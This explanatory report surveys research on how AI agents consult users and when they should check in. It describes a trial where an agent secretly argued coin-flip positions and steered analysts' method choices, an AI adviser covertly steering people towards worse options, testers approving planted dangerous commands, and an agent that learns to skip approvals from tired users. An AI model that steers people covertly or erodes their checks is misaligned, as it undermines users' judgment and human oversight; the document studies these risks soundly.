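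The study tested background facts, which an agent may handle better than instructions such as "use only sources from the past year". A report can also suit its user and still contain errors or leave out something important. The judging models produced no clear verdict on 37% of the pairs of final reports, and if the changed fact made no difference in any of those, the average would fall to roughly 0.5. Human checking was also limited, as Liu and colleagues extrapolated their agreement figures for 312 items from an audit of 13.

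### The coin-flip trial

Consulting users also gives an agent a chance to influence them. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

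Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, studying an advisory service run by a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised farms' productivity by about 3–4%, and otherwise to end it. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield relative to operating costs |
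| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Whose benefit to estimate | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |

The board hadn't defined productivity, and each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI news outlet. Two competent analysts could therefore reach opposite recommendations from the same data.

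A coin flip decided which option the agent would argue for in each choice and in the final recommendation. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, gives the most detailed account of the agent's hidden instructions, which were to be honest, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

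A coin flip set the agent's side in each of the four choices of method, and the analysts took that side 86% of the time. If they either adopted the agent's side or decided independently on each choice, half of their independent decisions would still match it by chance. An 86% match rate would then mean that the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts 28% (0.72 + 0.28 ÷ 2 = 0.86).

The agent's side had a smaller effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent argued for it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The trial had only 50 analysts, so it could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

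The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the methods. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four coin flips about method to predict whether analysts would recommend expanding or ending the service. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore resist the agent's advice about what to recommend and still reach a conclusion largely determined by the coin flips.

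### Did the analysts know how much they had deferred?

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Analysts who didn't credit the agent may still have been aware of its influence. Someone persuaded by a colleague to measure yield per hectare will probably explain the choice by giving the reason, not by naming the colleague. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a manager reading their explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed.

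The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that users make about 70% of planning decisions. If an analyst says "let's use yield per hectare," Anthropic may count the choice as the analyst's even if the agent persuaded them to make it.

Much of the deference came from how the agent consulted the analysts. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent gave its own view before the analyst had taken a position, and that it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts probably had no opinion to give up. They knew the statistical methods but not farming, so it was not reckless for them to accept an honest argument for a reasonable option.

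The agent was also instructed to argue for one side, so the 86% may overstate how far people follow an ordinary agent. The trial used a single task with artificial data, and Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 analysts had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suspects that people are easier to influence on tasks that matter less to them, and considers the stakes of this task fairly low. Someone analysing their own hospital's death rates might argue with the agent more.

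But ordinary agents also favor particular options. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An ordinary agent may promote those options less strongly, but a user who asks it for a recommendation will usually get the same one as everyone else.

### Why questions can make people check less

The analysts' agent argued with them. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the assistant instead asked half of the 180 participants two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers.

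Each task came with three firm requirements and left three preferences open. One task, for example, was to choose a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install it personally or hire someone. A faulty recommendation would respect that preference but suggest a lock that took two weeks to arrive. The participant could spot the mistake by checking the recommendation against the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

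People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't report trusting the assistant significantly more. Zheng and colleagues found that they accepted more recommendations of every kind:

| Share accepted unchanged | No questions | After two questions |
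| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Recommendations that met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Recommendations that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

When the assistant had asked questions, participants accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations whose mistake concerned a topic it had asked about. They accepted 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere, close to the 39% accepted by participants who were asked no questions. The extra acceptance of faulty recommendations therefore came mostly from the topics the questions covered.

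Zheng and colleagues suggest that discussing a topic may make it feel settled, or that people may relax when they see that the answer follows their preference. Participants who were asked questions had also thought about two of the three topics beforehand, which could have made the recommendation quicker to read. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

By this measure, participants told good recommendations from bad ones about as well with questions as without them. The gap in acceptance between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. People who answered questions identified fewer of the planted mistakes in their requests for changes (30%, compared with 38%), but that difference could be due to chance. The questions seem mainly to have made people more likely to accept recommendations.

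Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Two-thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty. If only 50 in every 1,000 were faulty, and people accepted good and faulty ones at the same rates as in the experiment, the assistant's questions would lead them to accept about 140 more good recommendations and six or seven more faulty ones. That would be worthwhile for choosing earbuds, but perhaps not for signing leases.

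The results may not fully apply to research agents. The recommendations were about 200 words long and had no consequences for participants. A research report can run to many pages, so checking it takes far more effort, and a reader who feels understood has more reason to skip the checking. But someone who needs the report for work has more to lose by missing a mistake.

### Feeling consulted and being in control

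Both experiments suggest that people can like being consulted without gaining much control over the result. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of control. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment in which an AI adviser secretly steered people towards worse options. In financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, 87% of participants still called the adviser helpful, as did 79% when it also used established persuasion techniques. Ordinary products shouldn't have such a hidden aim, but anyone relying on these ratings would have had little warning of the steering.

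Approval can be just as empty. Most of the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code trial approved the dangerous commands planted in their permission prompts.

Opening questions may still give users some control by letting them say what they want, even if they are a poor way to catch the agent's mistakes. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions later asked for fewer changes based on personal preference (11% of recommendations, down from 19%), presumably because the assistant had already taken their preferences into account. The results from Liu and colleagues also suggest that facts given at the start reach the final recommendations.

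A second reply is that the analysts' agent consulted them badly. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the researchers suggest having agents present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) similarly suggests giving the agent standing instructions to make such choices explicit and explain why the analyst might choose differently.

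The trial provides a little support for asking analysts for their view first. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time and held their ground 40% of the time. Overall, analysts went against the agent in only 14% of decisions. The 40% figure probably comes from only a couple of dozen decisions, though, and because the trial didn't randomly assign analysts to give their view first, those who did may have been more stubborn to begin with.

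Users might also keep more control if they were better informed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test.

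In the coin-flip trial, by contrast, neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two results are consistent if expertise mainly helps people recognise wrong answers. The analysts' choices had no wrong answers, so they would have found nothing to reject even if they had checked carefully.

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, argues that someone who hands a data analysis to an agent needs to understand which methods it used and whether the results are reproducible. The analysts in the trial could have met both requirements, since they knew which methods they had used and someone else could have rerun them. But most would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way.

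Defenders of agents could also argue that the help was worth the influence. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it, and the agent's users also finished faster. However, those percentages represent about three analyses out of 50 and six out of 11, and the 11 analysts without the agent had chosen to work without AI rather than being randomly assigned. The agent may well have prevented coding mistakes, but that is a benefit of using it rather than of being consulted by it.

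When many people use the same agent, its preference for certain methods can mislead readers even if every analysis is sound. Suppose 20 teams study the same question with an agent that nearly always suggests the same methods. If they follow its suggestions as often as the analysts in the trial did, most of their reports will use those methods, and a reader could easily mistake the reports for 20 independent judgements. Asking each team to approve the methods would do little to prevent this unless the teams formed their own views before seeing the agent's suggestions.

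## When does a check-in save more time than it costs?

A check-in saves time if it catches a mistake before the agent builds more work on top of it. If the agent has made no mistake, the check-in only makes the task take longer. How often the agent should check in therefore depends on how reliable it is, how long each check-in takes and how much time is lost when a mistake is found late. It also depends on whether the user is waiting for the result or busy with something else.

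### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this trade-off. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, including booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task but only the finished result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check.

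Most of the users dealt with mistakes the same way. They compared the final screenshot with what they had asked for (confirming). If it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake (diagnosing). They told the agent how to fix it (correcting), then waited while it repeated everything from that step on (redoing).

The model uses the chance that each step goes right and the time each part of this cycle takes. If these are the same for every step, and the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, the expected time to finish with the next check after step *j* is:

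```
T(i, j) = C + p^(j−i) · B(j)
            + Σ p^(m−i−1) · (1−p) · [ (m−i)·D + F + (j−m+1)·R + B(m−1) ]
```

Here *p* is the chance that a step goes right and *C* is the time the check takes. *B*(*j*) is the expected time for the rest of the task if the software places all later checks as well as possible, and applies if there was no mistake. The sum covers each place *m* where the first mistake could be. In that case the user inspects *m* − *i* steps at *D* seconds each and spends *F* seconds explaining the correction. The agent then redoes *j* − *m* + 1 steps at *R* seconds each, and the task continues from the last correct step. (The agent's first attempt at each step takes the same time under any schedule, so the formula leaves it out.)

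The rule is to choose the *j* that makes this time shortest. The task always ends with a check, so the algorithm starts there and works backwards. In the full model, reliability and timing can also vary from step to step. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with an unreliable stretch in the middle, the algorithm put more checks there.

The model assumes that users recognise mistakes when they check and that every step is either right or wrong. Neither assumption always held for the eight participants. They missed an error in five of 40 trials. In the hotel task, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it wasn't obvious whether that was a mistake. The model also can't represent a choice between three equally cheap flavours of sparkling water, where no option is wrong but the user may still want to choose.

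### 48 people and one alternative

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Everyone supervised each task twice with different content, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had an error in the same position.

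| Average seconds per task | One check at the end | Checks placed by the model | Time saved |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Shopping | 273 | 225 | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 233 | 216 | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 314 | 265 | 15.6% |
| All tasks | 265 | 229 | 13.5% |

The overall saving was 13.54%, or about 36 seconds per task. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred the single check and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

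Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The comparison seems to include only runs that contained an error. Each participant also did one error-free run, but the main result covers three pairs per person, and the runs with errors would account for all three. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues used to place the checks, about a third of real runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only slow those down. If the checks slowed error-free runs by about as much as they slowed runs with a late error, the average time saving would fall to roughly 8%. But some real runs would contain several errors, making the extra checks more useful.

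Nearly all of the 36 seconds saved came from the agent having less to redo. On average, the agent was working for 78% of each run, while participants spent 32 seconds confirming and 22 seconds diagnosing. Intermediate checks cut diagnosis time by 17%, or about 4 seconds, but participants spent more time confirming. Saving agent time helps someone who is waiting at the screen, but not someone who would have spent that time on other work.

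Participants may not have waited that whole time either. Seven runs of about four minutes each would take nearly half an hour, but Zhou and colleagues report that sessions lasted about 15 minutes. The simulation may have shortened the agent's working time and added the rest by calculation.

The experiment also didn't test other schedules with people. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared their model with randomly placed checks. The best random schedules used the same number of checks and were only slightly slower, so the number of checks seems to matter much more than their exact positions. Participants might have been just as happy with a check every few steps.

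Finally, the model counts only time. Some participants also cared about other things, and one wanted frequent checks for planning a trip but only a final check for adding groceries to a cart. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can lose money or permanently delete a file, and suggest that future versions could require a check before high-stakes actions, even if the agent is very reliable.

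### How reliability changes the best spacing

Suppose a task has 20 one-minute steps, and each check takes half a minute. If the user finds a mistake, the agent redoes every step since the last check and gets them all right the second time.

With a 3% chance of error per step, a stretch of five steps has a 14% chance of containing a mistake (1 − 0.97⁵). Checking every five steps therefore takes 20 minutes for the work, two minutes for the four checks and an average of 2.8 minutes for redoing, or 24.8 minutes in total. The same calculation gives these expected times, in minutes:

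| Chance of error per step | 3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Check every step | 30.6 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Check every five steps | 24.8 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Check every ten steps | 26.3 | 22.0 | 21.2 |
| Check once, at the end | 29.6 | 22.4 | 20.9 |

At 3%, checking every five steps is the fastest of these options, and a single check at the end is nearly as slow as checking every step. At 0.5%, checking every ten steps is fastest, and a single check is slightly faster than checking every five. At 0.1%, the single check is fastest.

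When errors are rare, the best spacing between check-ins is roughly √(*c*/*e*) steps, where *c* is the time a check takes, measured in steps, and *e* is the chance of error per step. This gives about four steps at an error rate of 3%, ten at 0.5%, and 22 at 0.1%, which is longer than the whole task. The error rate has to fall to a quarter of its value for the best spacing to double.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated 16-step task. Their model placed a check after almost every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, but kept only the final check when they succeeded 99% of the time.

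An extra check can still save time before an action that nobody can undo. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of error per step, and at step 11 it emails customers figures it worked out in the first ten steps. The figures have a 1% chance of being wrong. If sorting out a wrong email takes two hours, this risk adds an average of 1.2 minutes to the single-check schedule, for a total of 22.1 minutes. A check after step 10 would catch the error before the email is sent and keep the total at 21.2 minutes. The extra check is worthwhile whenever the clean-up would take more than about half an hour.

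The checks in the experiment let people review finished steps, which works only if the agent can redo them. For an irreversible step, such as sending an email, the user needs a permission prompt or some other stop beforehand.

### Agents waiting for people

The example assumes that the user answers immediately. Suppose each check also leaves the agent idle for five minutes while the user finishes something else. At a 3% error rate, the task now takes 44.8 minutes with a check every five steps, 36.3 minutes with a check every ten, and 34.6 minutes with a single check at the end. The single check is now the quickest, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed.

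In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) describe human attention as the bottleneck for what the company's agents can produce. They found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

Check-ins didn't necessarily waste 80% of the time, because an agent that has finished its job also waits for the next message. The figure may also include sessions that employees left open over lunch. When several agents work for one person, each will also spend much of its time waiting while that person deals with the others. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the paper never discusses whether idle agents matter to the business. If an idle agent costs little, the user's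 attention matters more, and running more agents doesn't increase it.

People can't keep up by reading faster, either. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports their estimates as 12 hours for marketing and communications, 43 for finance and accounting, and 424 for engineering and research. An engineer who spent an entire 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of the output. Much of it may not be worth reading, but someone still has to decide which parts to read.

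Agents give users little help in deciding which check-ins need an immediate answer. One engineer compared them to children who announce, "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency," with as much concern as a child with a bleeding finger. If every request sounds equally urgent, the user has to stop and look at each one to find out which can wait.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of Anthropic employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents, or "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22%. This work includes building tools that show what agents are doing and, in one case Hochstein mentions, building an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Anthropic's staff use agents unusually heavily, so most people probably don't spend this much time managing them yet. But the number of check-ins grows with the number of agents, so a frequency that suits one agent could be unmanageable with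 ten.

### Learning when one developer wants to be asked

Zhou and colleagues set the same check-in timings for everyone in their experiment. Hedwig, the experimental coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, instead adjusts its check-ins to each developer. In the Shukla team's survey of 21 engineers, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The engineers' most common worries were subtle bugs that get through review (13) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). Twenty of the 21 had programmed for at least eight years, so less experienced developers might answer differently.

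Developers can give Hedwig firm rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, and the software enforces them regardless of the language model's output. For everything else, a statistical classifier estimates whether the developer would accept the proposed action without a check-in. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, the model's confidence, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The classifier adjusts its weights after each new decision by the developer.

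In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, Hedwig silently approves actions that score above 0.90. It also approves those between 0.20 and 0.90, but lists them for the developer to inspect afterwards. It stops to ask only when an action scores below 0.20. Five approvals for changes to a minor file make Hedwig less likely to check in about that file, while three refusals for another file make it more likely to check in about that one.

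Hedwig also saves the developer's corrections and instructions as short notes and adds the relevant ones to later requests. In the demonstration, the model stops to ask how a new function should receive its input. When a related task comes up in the next session, it finds the answer in its notes and doesn't ask again, so the total falls from four check-ins to three.

Shukla and colleagues haven't tested Hedwig with users. They trained it on the invented decisions of a cautious developer and a permissive one, then gave it two small programming tasks with 11 changes to files. A language model judged that the cautious developer would want four check-ins and the permissive one none.

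| | Cautious developer | Permissive developer |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Check-ins the judge considered necessary | 4 | 0 |
| Check-ins by Hedwig | 6, including all 4 | 4 |
| Check-ins by Claude Code with written instructions | 2, both necessary | 0 |

Hedwig was better for the cautious developer and worse for the permissive one. The comparison leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, which would have given the cautious developer more chances to object. Shukla and colleagues ran each version only once and describe the test as illustrative.

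According to Shukla and colleagues' explanation of the learned weights' signs, the cautious developer's decisions made Hedwig more likely to approve risky kinds of change automatically, and the permissive developer's decisions made it less likely to do so. Either the explanation has the signs reversed or the classifier learned to weight this feature in the wrong direction.

### Learning what users want or how tired they are

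A more basic objection is that Hedwig learns from approvals, and people often approve without reading. If a developer approves at least 90% of the agent's actions, Hedwig records a preference for fewer check-ins and skips the approval step for low-risk plans, whether the developer was reading carefully or was just tired. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users refused 7% of permission prompts on average, and in August that they refused 3%. If every user saw the same number of prompts, fewer than 70% could have refused more than 10% at the March rate, so at least 30% would have met Hedwig's threshold. At least 70% would have met it at the August rate.

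The mistake could also perpetuate itself, because once Hedwig starts approving a type of action silently, the developer has fewer chances to refuse it and the classifier gets less evidence that it was wrong. A week of careless approvals before a deadline could reduce check-ins long after the deadline.

Zhou and colleagues' model would have the same problem if it learned from users' confirmations. They suggest updating the agent's estimated reliability as successes and failures accumulate. Suppose the estimate starts at 90%, based on nine successes and one failure, and the user then confirms 90 steps without looking. The estimate rises to 99%, and their 16-step example then needs only one check under the model, even if the agent still makes a mistake every ten steps.

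Hedwig still asks trusted developers about files it hasn't read before and about changes to the interfaces that other code depends on, which explains the four unnecessary check-ins for the permissive developer. It can't skip plan approval when a task involves security-sensitive files. Developers can see the preferences it has inferred and withdraw its freedom in one area without resetting the others. It also records how carefully they review changes, but the 90% rule is based only on how often they approve. Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether a change is reversible, so frequent approvals of reversible changes might make it less cautious about irreversible ones.

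It may make sense to ask tired users less often. If a user approves a check-in without reading it, the check-in protects nobody, so removing it saves time and loses little. But removing it is safe only if something else, such as tests or an automated reviewer, catches the mistakes. The same user might still read a plan carefully or answer a clear question about which database to change, so a record of approvals can't show whether they want fewer check-ins or better ones.

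What happens after an approval is better evidence than the approval itself. If the developer later undoes an action or corrects the agent, or if the tests fail, the approval was probably a mistake. Hedwig already records corrections and test results, and it could give them more weight than approvals made in under a second. It could also keep requesting approval for a small random sample of the actions it would otherwise approve silently, to keep collecting evidence about them. A tired user might still approve these without reading them, so the agent would occasionally need to show a change that is known to be wrong, and that it won't carry out, to test whether the user is still checking.
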